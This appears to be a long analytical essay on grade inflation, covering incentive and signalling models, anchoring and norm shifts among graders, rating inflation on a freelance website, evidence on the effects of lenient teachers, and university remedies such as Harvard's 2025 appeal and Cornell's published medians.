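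One of the two possible mistakes is also worse for the instructor than the other. Instructors who are needlessly lenient give some students a slightly better grade than they earned, and nobody complains. Strict instructors may lose their jobs if evaluations do depend on grades. So it can be sensible for untenured instructors to grade leniently even if they think the effect of grades on evaluations is probably small.

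### Why a school may not object

Deans and departments could try to stop grade inflation, but they also want their graduates to get good jobs. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) shows how this wish can lead a school to inflate grades even when employers fully understand what it is doing.

In one model of grade inflation, a school has strong and mediocre students, and the share of strong ones varies from year to year. The school knows that share. Employers see how many A's the school gives but can't tell whether a large number means strong students or easy grading.

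Suppose that 60% of students are strong in a good year and 40% in a bad year, and that the two kinds of year are equally common. Employers would pay strong students $80,000 and mediocre ones $50,000 if they could tell them apart. In a bad year, the school can give A's only to the strong 40%, or it can give A's to 60% of students, as if the year had been good. The chance that it inflates in a bad year is

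p = [π/(1 − π)] × (φ_F/φ_U) × 1/(R − 1)

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Here π is the chance of a good year, φ_F and φ_U are the shares of strong students in good and bad years, and R is how much the school cares about a strong student's wage relative to a mediocre student's. If R = 3, then p = 1 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the school inflates in three bad years out of four.

Employers who see 60% A's therefore put the chance that the year was good at 57%, and offer each A student about $75,700. If the year was bad, each strong student loses about $4,300 and each mediocre student with an A gains about $25,700. There are twice as many strong students as mediocre ones with A's, and the school gives each strong student three times the weight, so the gain and the loss cancel exactly. If the school inflated less often, employers would trust its A's more and it would benefit from inflating,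 whereas if it inflated more often, it would do better by grading honestly.

Employers discount the school's grades, but leniency still helps its weaker students because employers can't tell in which years the grades are inflated. The school as a whole does worse than it would if employers could see each student's ability. In good years, its strong students earn their A's but get $75,700 instead of $80,000. The school would like to promise honest grading, but employers have no reason to believe the promise because the school could gain by breaking it in any bad year.

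The formula also implies that a school with more frequent good years will inflate more often, because its claim to have excellent students is easier to believe. This may be part of why elite universities give so many A's. Inflation can also spread between schools that tend to have good years together, because employers who see many A's at one will find many A's at the other more credible. Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, also conclude that inflation is contagious, but with a different model. In their model, a university that gives good grades to bad students ignores how this lowers the average quality of students with good grades.

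Sievertsen cites a Swedish study that found more grade inflation in municipalities where schools competed more, which is some evidence that competition matters. Sievertsen also describes an extension of the signalling model in which employers remember a school's generous grading and hold it against the next cohort. This reduces inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

Chan and colleagues assume that a school knows exactly how able each student is and can choose how many A's to give. Few universities control their instructors' grading that closely. Their model is probably better at explaining why administrators tolerate lenient grading than why instructors start grading leniently.

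### What incentives explain poorly

The timing of the rise doesn't fit the incentive account very well. Chan and colleagues cite work from as early as 1972 on instructors who trade easy grades for better ratings and enrolments, yet the rise in college grades paused in the 1970s. *Is the Sky Falling?* (Pattison, Grodsky and Muller, 2013) reports that grades at four-year colleges dropped in the decades after 1972 while high school grades rose. That result depends on the dates compared, but student pressure evidently did not raise college grades continuously.

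The rise in Harvard's grades also doesn't quite match its change to compulsory evaluations in 2008. Claybaugh thinks the change intensified competition between instructors, and it may have, but grades continued their usual slow rise in the early 2010s and sped up only later in the decade. High school grades are harder to explain this way. They have risen faster than college grades since the mid-1980s, although high school teachers generally depend much less on student ratings and don't have to attract students to each course. Complaints from parents and competition between schools could be part of the explanation, but those incentives differ from the ones researchers have studied most closely in universities.

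Job security should protect tenured professors from much of this pressure. Morrill predicts that the strictest graders will be senior researchers who dislike large classes, and cites evidence that tenured and tenure-track faculty prefer lower grades than lecturers do. One Harvard respondent said honest grading had felt possible only after tenure. But Claybaugh reports that tenured faculty feel the pressure too, because they want to draw students into their subjects, and that grades rose in a similar pattern in most courses. Breaking down the rise by instructors' rank would be a useful test, because tenured professors' grades should have risen much less if job insecurity were the main cause.

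Some Harvard instructors graded leniently without expecting anything in return. For about a decade, the College urged faculty to remember that students were stressed and that some had arrived less prepared, and many instructors responded by relaxing requirements and raising grades. They may have come to see leniency as part of good teaching, in which case they were no longer departing from a standard they believed in.

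Chan and colleagues say that they are explaining why grades are too high, not why they keep rising. Morrill's model has the same limitation, since constant pressure produces a constant share of A's. If evaluations became more important once, grades would rise once and then stay there. A rise lasting decades would need pressure that kept growing, or an optimum that moved. In the model, restraint always pulls an instructor back towards the same share of A's, but a real instructor may judge what share is normal by what colleagues gave last year.

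## How last year's grades become this year's standard

An instructor who gives high grades to protect an evaluation score still has a private idea of what an A should require. But many instructors probably get that idea partly from the grades their colleagues already give. If those grades have risen, a new instructor can copy them in good faith and grade leniently without gaining anything by it.

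In psychology, anchoring is the pull of an earlier or familiar value on a new judgment. For example, an examiner who can see that a colleague gave a script 25 tends to give it a mark closer to 25. A norm shift is a change in what graders as a group regard as the right grade for work of a given quality. The wish not to stand out is harder to classify. It gives instructors an incentive to conform, but it raises the grades they give only if their colleagues already grade high.

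### What people at Harvard treat as normal

"No one wants to be an outlier," Claybaugh writes of Harvard's faculty, who know that others will judge how tough their grading is by comparing it with their colleagues'. New instructors are surprised at how lenient the grading is, and long-time instructors are struck by how different it is from the recent past. Someone who studied at Harvard in the early 2020s and stayed on to teach could make neither comparison, and might find the current grades normal.

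Students also arrive used to getting A's. The class that entered in 2025 had a median high school GPA of 3.89, so for most of them anything lower than an A was unusual. In Harvard's survey, students almost always talked about grades in terms of effort, and they thought it unfair to work hard and not get an A. Only one student talked about showing skill or mastering the material. The College surveyed mainly peer advisers and members of a student academic committee, chosen because they could speak for others, so they may not be typical. But if most students do think this way, an instructor who gives a B for diligent, mediocre work will seem to be breaking an agreement.

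The College's appeals on behalf of struggling students probably changed the norm among faculty too. One instructor described "a radical shift from providing critical feedback to providing emotional support". Better job security wouldn't necessarily reverse that shift.

The survey can't show how much of the rise came from such beliefs. Claybaugh describes both the fear of being an outlier and competition for students, and an instructor who worries about being the strictest in the department may mainly be worried about enrolment.

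### How far an earlier mark pulls a later one

The best evidence of anchoring in marking comes from experiments in which examiners re-mark scripts with the first examiner's marks either visible or removed. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, did this with 200 GCSE scripts in English and 200 in Classical Greek. In each subject, two senior examiners each re-marked all 200 scripts, 100 with the original marks and comments and 100 without, so that every script was re-marked once each way.

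| | Original marks | Re-marked with the originals removed | Re-marked with the originals visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, average mark out of 40 | 22.08 | 25.31 | 22.73 |
| English, average gap from the original mark | – | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| Classical Greek, average mark out of 60 | 43.72 | 43.93 | 44.09 |
| Classical Greek, average gap from the original mark | – | 1.97 | 0.67 |

When the senior English examiners marked independently, they gave over three marks more than the original examiners. When they could see the original marks, that difference shrank by about 80%. The typical gap on a single script shrank by about two thirds in both English and Greek, though it was much smaller in Greek to begin with because the Greek questions mostly asked for specific answers. This fits Laming's explanation, cited in *Examiners' annotations*, that earlier marks sway examiners where the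 mark scheme leaves them uncertain. University essays usually leave the grader more uncertain than a Greek exam does.

The second examiners could see the first examiners' comments as well as their marks, so some of the agreement may not be anchoring. A comment can point out a strength the second examiner would have missed, and then it is reasonable to agree with the first examiner.

Earlier experiments found the same pattern. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, reported that removing earlier marks and comments made a considerable difference to how far examiners agreed, but used different scripts for the two conditions. Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, gave every examiner the same 100 scripts. In English, five of the eight pairs who marked independently differed significantly in their average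 marks, compared with two of the eight pairs in which one examiner could see the other's marks. In business studies, the numbers were five of eight and one of seven. Fearnley had tried to match severe examiners with lenient ones in the pairs who shared marks, so those pairs should have differed more than the others if seeing the marks had no influence.

Seeing the first examiner's marks also made the second examiner less useful. When two English examiners marked independently, their average was 0.8 marks closer to a senior examiner's mark than a single examiner's mark was. The gain was only 0.4 marks when the second examiner could see the first one's marks.

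Not every number has this effect. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, randomly assigned researchers to see different numbers before judging papers they had previously cited, and found that citation counts had scarcely any effect. Comparison can also push judgments the other way. *Marking consistency over time* cites a finding by Spear that examiners mark weak work more harshly when they have just read good work. The same may happen over longer periods. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, report that people judged unchanged chatbots more harshly as better ones appeared.

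So anchoring is strong when a grader can see an earlier mark on the same piece of work. But an instructor marking this year's essays has no earlier marks to look at, and at most knows roughly how many A's students in the course usually get. None of these experiments tested whether that knowledge changes where the instructor sets the cut-off.

Anchoring also can't start a rise. In Vidal Rodeiro's experiment, the senior English examiners would have raised the marks by three points, but seeing the earlier marks kept theirs close to the old level. Anchoring could preserve a rise that had another cause, because once grades have gone up, the higher grades are the familiar ones.

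### Why conformity alone doesn't raise the average

Morrill extends the model of a single instructor's choice to a department in which instructors pay a price for grading differently from their colleagues. Morrill has in mind a penalty from the head of department, which could be as mild as informal pressure, but an instructor's own dislike of being an outlier would work the same way. The simplest version subtracts this term from each instructor's payoff:

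(ρ/2) × (g − average g)²

Here g is again the share of A's and ρ is the weight of the penalty. Each instructor then chooses

g = [λ/(λ + ρ)] × preferred g + [ρ/(λ + ρ)] × average g

where λ is net restraint, as before, and preferred g is what the instructor would choose without the penalty.

If ρ equals λ, the two instructors who preferred to give 80% and 20% A's each move halfway to the average of 50%, so they give 65% and 35%. The average stays the same, but the variance falls from 0.09 to 0.0225. If they had preferred 90% and 30%, they would give 75% and 45%, and the average would stay at 60%. Conformity pulls lenient instructors down as much as it pulls strict ones up, so it neither causes nor reverses inflation. Morrill shows that this holds for other smooth penalties too, as long as instructors' preferences are spread symmetrically around the average.

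Restraint keeps a department of conformists from drifting into giving everyone an A, even though nobody would then be an outlier. Suppose instructors weigh restraint and conformity equally (ρ = λ), and they would all prefer to give 50% A's but currently give 100%. Each would want to drop to 75%, halfway back to the preferred level. Once everyone had done that, each would want to drop to 62.5%, and so on toward 50%.

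This argument fails if instructors have no restraint (λ = 0). An instructor with no preferred standard and no private reason to be lenient or harsh wants only to match the others. Any common level is then stable, whether 20% A's or 90%, so if something moves the whole department to a new level, the department stays there.

It can also fail if even a tiny departure from the average carries a penalty. Suppose instructors' preferences range from 20% to 80% A's and λ = 1. If the penalty for the first step away from the average is 0.5 per unit of distance, any common level from 30% to 70% is stable. If the penalty is 0.8, every level is stable, including all A's. Instructors in such a department could each have a view about the right standard and never act on it.

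In practice, instructors may conform to their colleagues' grading more readily when that means raising grades than when it means lowering them. Morrill cites Lehr's study of Occidental College, which sent instructors reports comparing their grades with their colleagues'. Grades in courses that had been graded low rose relative to other courses, while grades in courses that had been graded high did not change. Because the reports carried no penalty, the rise looks like an effect of learning the norm. But incentives could also explain it, since a strict instructor who learns that colleagues are more lenient also learns that students have easier courses to choose from.

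### How a small push becomes a long rise

Morrill's instructors respond to what their colleagues are doing now. Real instructors mostly know what their colleagues did last year, and this delay matters. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that the share of A's changes each year according to

new level = a × original standard + (1 − a) × last year's level + p

The weight a is how much graders still care about the original standard, and p is a constant yearly push from things like evaluations and complaints. If the original standard is 50% A's and p is 0.02, the share of A's develops like this:

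| Year | a = 0.1 | a = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 60% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% |
| 25 | 69% | 100% |
| 40 | 70% | 100% |

The level stops rising at p/a above the original standard, where the pull of that standard cancels the push. With a = 0.1, p/a is 20 points, so the share of A's settles at 70%. With a = 0, the share rises by two points every year until it reaches the ceiling. After five years the two cases are only two points apart, so an observer could easily mistake a rise that will level off at 70% for one that will continue to the ceiling.

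The formula follows from Morrill's model if every instructor has the same restraint λ and the same private pull towards leniency b, and conforms to last year's average instead of the current one. In that case a = λ/(λ + ρ) and p = b/(λ + ρ), so p/a = b/λ, which is how far each instructor would depart from the standard with no colleagues to copy. Conformity therefore doesn't change where grades end up, but it makes them take much longer to get there. Without it, a lasting increase in pressure would raise grades in a single step, whereas with a = 0.1 the rise lasts for decades. This removes one difficulty with the incentive account, which seemed to need pressure that kept growing.

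The weight a also determines how quickly grades fall back if the push stops. With a = 0.1, half of the excess disappears in about seven years. With a = 0, even a temporary push raises grades permanently.

### Rising ratings in an online labour market

Ratings outside education have drifted in a similar way, and one company's records show this in more detail than transcripts can. In *Reputation Inflation* (2020), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a website where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry, and rate them from one to five stars when each contract ends. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%.

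The freelancers may have improved, so the researchers looked for other measures of employers' satisfaction, such as the written comments that accompany ratings. They trained a statistical model to predict star ratings from early comments, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016, actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but predicted ratings reached only 4.25. By this estimate, employers had become somewhat more satisfied, and about 68% of the rise was inflation. The estimate depends on the method, since an earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise to lower standards. The 68% figure could also be too low, because comments may have become more flattering.

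A simpler comparison used the same comments in different years. Employers who wrote "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. This resembles regrading an old exam script, except that a word's meaning can change. If employers had started using "terrible" for smaller failings, the extra star would not be inflation.

The website also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% publicly gave more than four stars. From June 2014, employers gave this private feedback as a score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public rating for the same contracts rose slightly.

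Filippas and colleagues attribute the inflation to employers' wish to avoid the consequences of giving bad feedback. A bad rating makes it harder for the freelancer to find work, and the employer may feel guilty or face complaints. How much harm a rating does depends on what other employers usually give. Four stars does little harm when most ratings are below five, but it is a warning when 85% are perfect. Employers who don't want to do more harm than before therefore have to give higher ratings, which raises the average again.

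Their mathematical model supports only part of this account. It has just two ratings, good and bad, so it can't show a four turning from a good rating into a bad one. As more employers in the model give undeserved good ratings, a good rating becomes worth less, so a bad one reduces pay by less in comparison. With the researchers' example values, the loss in pay from a bad rating halves, from 0.36 to 0.18, as employers go from always honest to never honest. The model explains how ratings could rise from an honest start to an inflated level, but explaining the spiral requires a scale with more than two ratings.

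Better evidence that raters avoid low scores because of their consequences comes from March 2015, when the website began publishing each freelancer's average private score. Private scores started rising almost at once, while the tone of the written comments changed little. The gap between the two widened by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. In the study's preferred analysis, which compares each employer with itself, it widened by 0.07 points at first and then by another 0.01 a month. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain this, because the website updated the average only after every five new scores, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which. Employers apparently did not want to harm freelancers, much as many Harvard instructors did not want to harm struggling students. The effect was small, though, and the gradual increase could reflect either a moving norm or employers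 slowly finding out about the change.

Average ratings also rose in the four other online marketplaces for which the researchers had data, including one for holiday homes and another for freelance work. The researchers did not measure how much of the increase in these marketplaces was inflation.

### Telling a shifted norm from an incentive

Suppose an essay got a B in 1995, and an instructor today privately thinks it deserves a B+ but would give it an A if a student handed it in. The rise from B to B+ comes from a shift in norms, and the rise from there to an A comes from incentives. To measure both, researchers would need to ask today's instructors to regrade old work twice, once in confidence and once as if the student would see the grade.

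Existing data are more informative about incentives than about private standards. The freelance website's private scores show that many employers' public ratings were higher than their honest opinions, and about half of the Harvard faculty surveyed said they could not award the grades students had earned. Neither result shows whether private standards had also fallen, because the website collected private scores only late in the period and the Harvard survey covered current grading, not work from twenty years earlier.

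Another test is whether grades fall after a temporary upward pressure on them ends. If incentives alone determined grades, they should fall quickly, whereas a shifted norm would keep them high. The pandemic created such pressure, and grades mostly stayed up afterwards, both at Harvard and in ACT's data on high schools. This favours a norm shift, but not conclusively. The latest class in ACT's data, the class of 2024, started high school in 2020, so its GPAs include some pandemic grades. Some schools may also have kept their lenient rules.

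Instructors who change universities could provide a cleaner test. Someone who moves from a strict university to a lenient one faces the new incentives immediately but would probably take longer to absorb a new idea of what an A requires. A sudden rise in the grades they give would therefore point to incentives, while a gradual rise would point to norms.

Harvard's proposal for fixing its grading may also reflect a shifted norm. Claybaugh suggests that instructors might aim for the distribution of grades they gave in 2015, when grading was "not overly stringent". But grades had already risen a long way by then, and returning to the 2015 level would undo only a little over half of the rise since 2005.

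## What is lost when grades rise

Whether Harvard should undo even half of the rise depends on how much harm the higher grades do. ArtsJournal's *Grade Inflation Is An Inflated Concern* describes an economic study whose authors, with two exceptions, saw little harm in the gradual increases they found, since faculty lose nothing by giving higher grades and students like getting them. This fits Morrill's comparison of grades with prices. If every grade at a university rose by 0.3 points, a reader who knew about the change could subtract 0.3 and recover all the information in the old grades.

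The subtraction stops working at the top of the scale. A student who used to average 3.7 and one who used to average 4.0 would both now average 4.0, so their transcripts would no longer distinguish them.

### Harvard at the ceiling

Harvard gives its highest honours, summa cum laude, to students above a GPA cut-off that the dean announces each May. According to Claybaugh, the cut-off was 3.976 in 2022 and 3.989 in 2025, on a scale that ends at 4. If an A- counts as 3.67, a student who took 32 courses could have cleared the cut-off in 2022 with two A-'s and the rest A's, but in 2025 with only one A-.

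A single grade can decide who gets the highest honours, and that grade may depend on who taught the course. Students complain that grading differs between subjects, courses, and even sections of the same course. Claybaugh writes that a preliminary look at the data suggests they may be right.

Harvard's prize committees struggle to choose between candidates with the same GPA. Some use confidential letters to find out which A students stood out, while others judge whose courses were more demanding. Students can't see how committees make either judgment, and Claybaugh worries that the process invites bias. Graduate and professional schools also increasingly report trouble telling Harvard students apart.

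Students also lose information about themselves. One instructor said an A could reward "anything from outstanding work to reasonably satisfactory work". A student who gets an A in both chemistry and history can't tell from the grades which subject they are better at.

Compression may also reinforce itself. "We are terrified of the A-," one student told the College, and Claybaugh reports that students choose courses that seem to guarantee an A over courses they would find more valuable. This pushes their GPAs closer together, which makes each A- more damaging. The evidence comes from what a selected group of students and faculty told the College, so it doesn't establish how common the behaviour is, but the fear is reasonable with a cut-off of 3.989.

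### What employers do with coarser grades

Employers don't usually need to pick out the top few students, so they might still cope well if they knew how a school graded. Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026), in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, tested this with 926 American adults who acted as hiring managers. About half had taken part in hiring before. The candidates were college students and recent graduates who had taken a 20-question maths test and reported their SAT maths scores.

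Each manager saw nine profiles, which differed only in the candidate's gender and letter grade on the test. For each profile, the manager estimated the candidate's test score and then offered a wage on the SAT's scale of 200 to 800. Managers could earn a bonus for offers close to the candidate's actual SAT score.

The researchers randomly assigned managers to one of three grading schemes. One used nine grades from C- to A+, another used only B-, B and B+, and the last used only A-, A and A+. Managers knew that all three schemes had been applied to the same candidates and that each grade within a scheme went to roughly the same number of people. A B+ in the B-only scheme and an A+ in the A-only scheme therefore both meant that the candidate was in the top third.

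The managers seem to have understood this, since they gave nearly identical estimates of the cut-offs in the two schemes. Yet they judged that candidates with A's had scored 4.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher than candidates with the equivalent B's. They also offered wages 12 to 14 SAT points higher, on average, than managers in either of the other schemes.

Pu and colleagues then estimated how much weight managers gave to the grade and how much to their prior beliefs about the candidates. The table also shows how offers differed from those under the nine-grade scheme.

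| Grades shown | Weight on the grade | Weight on prior beliefs | Offers to the top third | Offers to the bottom third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C- to A+ | 92% | 7% | – | – |
| B- to B+ | 57% | 42% | 39 points lower | 51 points higher |
| A- to A+ | 73% | 28% | 18 points lower | 63 points higher |

It makes sense to rely less on a grade that separates candidates less finely, but managers had no good reason to rely more on an A than on an equivalent B, and they reported similar confidence in both. The researchers suggest that there is "something special about an A". The managers knew that all three schemes covered the same candidates and still paid more for an A, which is some evidence against the view that readers adjust.

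Greater reliance on prior beliefs also gave stereotypes more influence. Some managers expected men to be better at maths and others expected the opposite. Each extra point of difference between a manager's expectations of men and women widened the gap in that manager's wage offers by 0.32 points with nine grades and by 0.64 points with inflated grades. There was no significant gender gap overall because the managers' expectations went in both directions.

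The total loss of accuracy was modest. With nine grades, the typical offer missed the candidate's true ability by about 22% of the average wage, and coarser grades raised this by about 1.5 percentage points. Real inflation may do more damage, since only a third of candidates in the experiment got the top grade, whereas 60% of grades at Harvard are top grades. On the other hand, managers in the experiment saw one grade and no CV, and got no feedback on their guesses until the end, while real employers can learn from their mistakes. Pu and colleagues cite studies of actual grading changes in which inflated grades raised earnings at first, but the advantage faded as employers discovered what workers could do.

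### Whether students study less

Even an employer who reads grades perfectly may get a worse graduate if easy grades lead students to learn less. In *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?*, Babcock (2010) used 12 quarters of course evaluations from the University of California, San Diego, to compare classes in the same course with the same instructor. Babcock estimated that students would study about 50% less if the average expected grade were an A than if it were a C.

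Study time depended mainly on the grades that classmates expected, not on the student's own expected grade. The cause was therefore probably something about the class as a whole, rather than able students expecting A's and needing less time to earn them. A lighter syllabus could also explain the pattern, since it would raise expected grades and reduce study time even if the grading standard stayed the same. Babcock argues that the true effect of easy grading is likely to be larger than the estimate, because students who study more have reason to expect better grades, which partly hides the tendency of easy grades to reduce studying.

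The gap between a C and an A is also far larger than the historical rise in average grades. If the effect is proportional to the rise in grades, a rise of half a letter grade would reduce study time by about an eighth. American students' study time fell by almost half between the 1960s and the 2000s, so by this rough calculation easier grading would explain about a quarter of the fall.

Harvard seems to be a counterexample, since reported study time per course rose there along with grades. But Claybaugh writes that students who are sure of an A tend to put their energy into additional courses or activities outside class. They may be working hard without trying to do better in any particular course.

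### What happens to students of lenient teachers

Denning and colleagues followed high school students in Los Angeles and Maryland to see whether lenient grading had lasting effects. They had to separate teachers who grade generously from teachers whose students deserve good grades. In simplified form, their model is:

grade = a × current test score + b × last year's grade + c × last year's test scores + other adjustments + teacher effect

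The teacher effect measures leniency. It is positive if a teacher's students get better grades than similar students with the same test scores elsewhere. The researchers predicted a teacher's leniency in a given year from that teacher's grading in other years, so an unusually good class couldn't make its own teacher look lenient.

A teacher with a high score might instead be teaching something useful that tests miss, such as how to work in groups. The researchers reply that such a skill should help students the following year, but these teachers' students did worse.

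They also measured leniency about passing separately, by replacing the grade in the model with whether the student got at least a D. They then estimated the effect of each kind of leniency while holding fixed the other kind and two measures of teacher quality. Controlling for teacher quality matters because lenient teachers tended to be worse at raising test scores, with a correlation of −0.41 in Los Angeles and −0.31 in Maryland.

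The table shows the estimated effects of spending one year with maths and English teachers who were, on average, one standard deviation more lenient.

| Outcome | Leniency about grades in general | Leniency about passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next year's maths score, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | No clear effect |
| Next year's English score, Los Angeles | −0.021 standard deviations | No clear effect |
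| Held back a year, Los Angeles | No clear effect | −1.2 percentage points |
| Graduated within five years, Los Angeles | −0.8 percentage points | +0.5 percentage points |
| Graduated within five years, Maryland | −0.1 percentage points | +0.2 percentage points |
| In college a year after high school, Maryland | −0.6 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Annual earnings one year after high school, Maryland | −$56 | +$40 |
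| Annual earnings six years after high school, Maryland | −$145 | No clear effect |

General leniency has small effects on test scores, but they are not trivial by the standards of research on teachers. In Los Angeles, its effect on maths was about a fifth as large as the effect of a similar difference in teachers' ability to raise test scores. In Maryland, where students took fewer tests, it had no clear effect on maths and only a small one on English.

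The two kinds of leniency probably differ in their effects because they change different decisions. A student who can get a B for what used to be C work has less reason to study. This applies to strong and weak students alike, and the researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in the effect on test scores. A student who gets an F, however, also earns no credit for the course and may have to repeat it or fail to graduate. A teacher who raises the F to a D removes that obstacle, and most of the benefit went to students who had entered high school with below-average grades.

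Passing leniency also did some harm, since it slightly reduced the share of students who completed a bachelor's degree. FutureEd, an education think tank, says that leniency lets students pass without building the skills they need afterwards. It also notes that the study can't directly show why general leniency does harm. Less studying is a plausible explanation, but Denning and colleagues did not measure study time.

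It was also hard to tell the two kinds of leniency apart. In Los Angeles their correlation was 0.86, so the estimates depend on the minority of teachers who were lenient in one way but not the other. The correlation was much lower in Maryland, but 97 to 98% of students there passed their maths and English courses.

The study's most striking number is that a teacher who is one standard deviation more lenient about grades in general reduces students' lifetime earnings by $213,872 per year of teaching. The calculation is roughly

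0.9% × $522,000 × 92 students ÷ 2 teachers

Here 0.9% is the average reduction in earnings over the first six years after high school, and $522,000 is an estimate of the present value of a student's lifetime earnings. The calculation divides by two because the measured effect comes from a student's maths and English teachers together. The inputs are rounded, so they give a slightly higher total. The loss is about $2,300 per student, spread over a working life.

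This assumes that a percentage loss observed up to about age 24 lasts for an entire career. The loss might grow if less learning leads to worse jobs, or shrink as employers find out what people can do. The figure also comes from comparing teachers working in the same period, so a general rise in grades may not cost $2,300 per student. Part of the loss could come from falling behind students with stricter teachers, and a rise that affected all students equally would not cause that part. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the rise over time directly.

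Other research also suggests that strict grading helps students learn. Gershenson, Holt and Tyner found in *Making the Grade* that students of all abilities learned more in Algebra I and in later maths courses when their Algebra I teacher graded more strictly. Denning and colleagues criticize this study's measure of strictness because it partly captures teachers' skill at raising test scores. A study they cite of the US Naval Academy, where students were assigned to instructors at random, provides stronger evidence. It found that instructors who gave higher grades tended to harm their students' results in follow-on courses.

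### Evidence that leniency can help slightly

McKenzie and Allensworth (2025), in *Variability in the Grades Teachers’ Give*, reach a more favourable conclusion about leniency. They judged ninth-grade teachers in Chicago by their students' grades in the same subject the following autumn, when most of the students had different teachers. Suppose students in the district average 3.0 in both years. If one teacher's students average 3.5 in the class and 3.0 the next autumn, McKenzie and Allensworth count the teacher as half a point too lenient. They count a teacher as effective if the students do unusually well the next autumn.

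When teachers were equally effective, students whose teacher was one standard deviation more lenient finished high school with a GPA 0.064 points higher and were 0.4 percentage points more likely to graduate. McKenzie and Allensworth suggest that good grades may improve students' confidence. But about 0.02 points of the GPA gain probably comes from the generous grade itself, which counts towards the final average. A similar difference in effectiveness mattered more, adding 0.140 points to GPA and 1.4 percentage points to the graduation rate.

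The apparent conflict with the results from Los Angeles and Maryland depends largely on what "equally effective" means. If lenient grading leads students to learn less, they will get lower grades the next autumn, and the teacher will count as less effective under this method. McKenzie and Allensworth therefore hold fixed the main harm that critics expect from leniency and estimate only the remaining effects. Denning and colleagues also adjusted for later grades, but only as one part of a broader measure, so their estimate includes more of that harm.

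In Chicago, lenient teachers tended to be less effective, with a correlation of −0.48. Leniency may have caused some of the lower effectiveness, or weak teachers may give high grades for other reasons. Part of the correlation could also be an artefact, because any error that makes next autumn's grades look too low makes the teacher seem both less effective and more lenient.

The small benefits are also uncertain. When McKenzie and Allensworth controlled for differences between schools, leniency was associated with slightly lower tenth-grade grades and ACT scores. Their measure also combines leniency about passing with leniency about higher grades, so the gain in graduation may come from students who would otherwise have failed. They conclude that students benefit from demanding teachers only if the demands lead them to learn more, and that low grades alone harm them.

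### Three losses that can occur separately

When grades rise, a given grade can stop indicating the same level of achievement, students can become harder to rank, and the incentive to improve can weaken. People who disagree about whether grade inflation matters are often thinking of different losses.

The level of a grade loses its meaning when readers no longer know how good the work behind the grade was. This can happen even if the ranking of students stays intact, for example when every grade rises by 0.3 points and all remain well below the ceiling. Publishing the current cut-off would probably fix most of this problem, but the managers who saw only A's still overrated the candidates, even though they knew that each grade went to about a third of the candidates.

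When good and excellent work get the same grade, grades can't rank them, whether or not the standard has moved. The same problem arises if an LLM judge gives nearly every answer the same score. Knowing the cut-off doesn't help. Harvard's prize committees presumably know how their colleagues grade, but they still need the letters.

The incentive to improve depends on whether better work would earn a better grade. If the cut-off for an A is 75, a student who expects to score 80 gains nothing on the transcript by aiming for 95. But a lower cut-off can encourage a student who had given up on reaching the old one, so easier grading doesn't necessarily reduce everyone's effort. If students do work less, they learn less, and giving employers better information can't make up for that.

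## What has been tried to hold standards, and what worked

The remedies universities have tried for grade inflation address different problems. Several could restore the ranking of students without restoring the level of work that a grade stands for. That level is harder to restore because someone has to know what it used to be.

### Asking instructors to grade harder

The mildest remedy is to show instructors data about grades and hope they respond. Yale did this with its faculty, and Claybaugh reports that grades stayed high. A Yale committee later proposed a 100-point scale, which would have allowed finer distinctions at the top. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Committee rethinks solution to grade "compression"* reports that the committee dropped the idea, at a time when 62% of Yale's grades were A's or A-'s. Angelo (2026), in *‘The college grading system [is] almost meaningless’*, puts the share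 at 79%.

Occidental College's reports to instructors brought grades in different courses closer together without lowering the average grade. *Information and Inflation*, Lehr's study of the policy, used transcripts from 2009 to 2014 and found that the gap narrowed by 0.08 grade points, in every division except the sciences.

Harvard's appeal had a larger effect. Besides pointing faculty to their grades from 2015, Harvard used the October 2025 report to ask them to consider more seated exams and to give less weight to effort. In the autumn term, the share of A's fell to 53.4%, from 60.2% the year before. *Harvard gives fewer As after report exposed massive grade inflation* (Bilger, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said the College had not "expressly instructed" anyone to lower grades. But the College did try to make strict grading safer for instructors, whom Claybaugh told that reviewers would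 read their evaluation scores alongside the difficulty of their courses and their median grades.

It is too early to call this a success. The comparison is between one autumn term and a full academic year, and instructors knew that a committee was drafting stricter rules. The appeal also doesn't seem to have worked in every department. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) gives the share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses as 30% in 2015–16, 62% in 2024–25 and 66% in 2025–26, the year of the appeal.

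An appeal also leaves each instructor to bear the cost of responding to it.

### Publishing how courses are graded

A university can instead leave grades alone and help people interpret them. In April 1996, Cornell's Faculty Senate voted to publish each course's median grade online and print it on transcripts, as Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman (2009) describe in *Grade Information and Grade Inflation*. An A is less impressive next to a median of A than next to a median of B, so students would have less to gain from taking an easy course.

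But Cornell at first carried out only half of the plan, publishing the medians online, where students could use them to choose courses. The Cornell Daily Sun (2007) reports that the medians were to appear on transcripts only for students entering in 2008. For more than a decade, students could easily find the lenient courses, but employers could not identify them from a transcript. Visits to the website rose sharply when students were registering for courses or could still switch.

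Students moved toward leniently graded courses. According to Morrill, this shift accounted for about 45% of the later rise in Cornell's grades. Bar and colleagues found no faculty response, so this part of the rise did not require any instructor to change their grade cut-offs.

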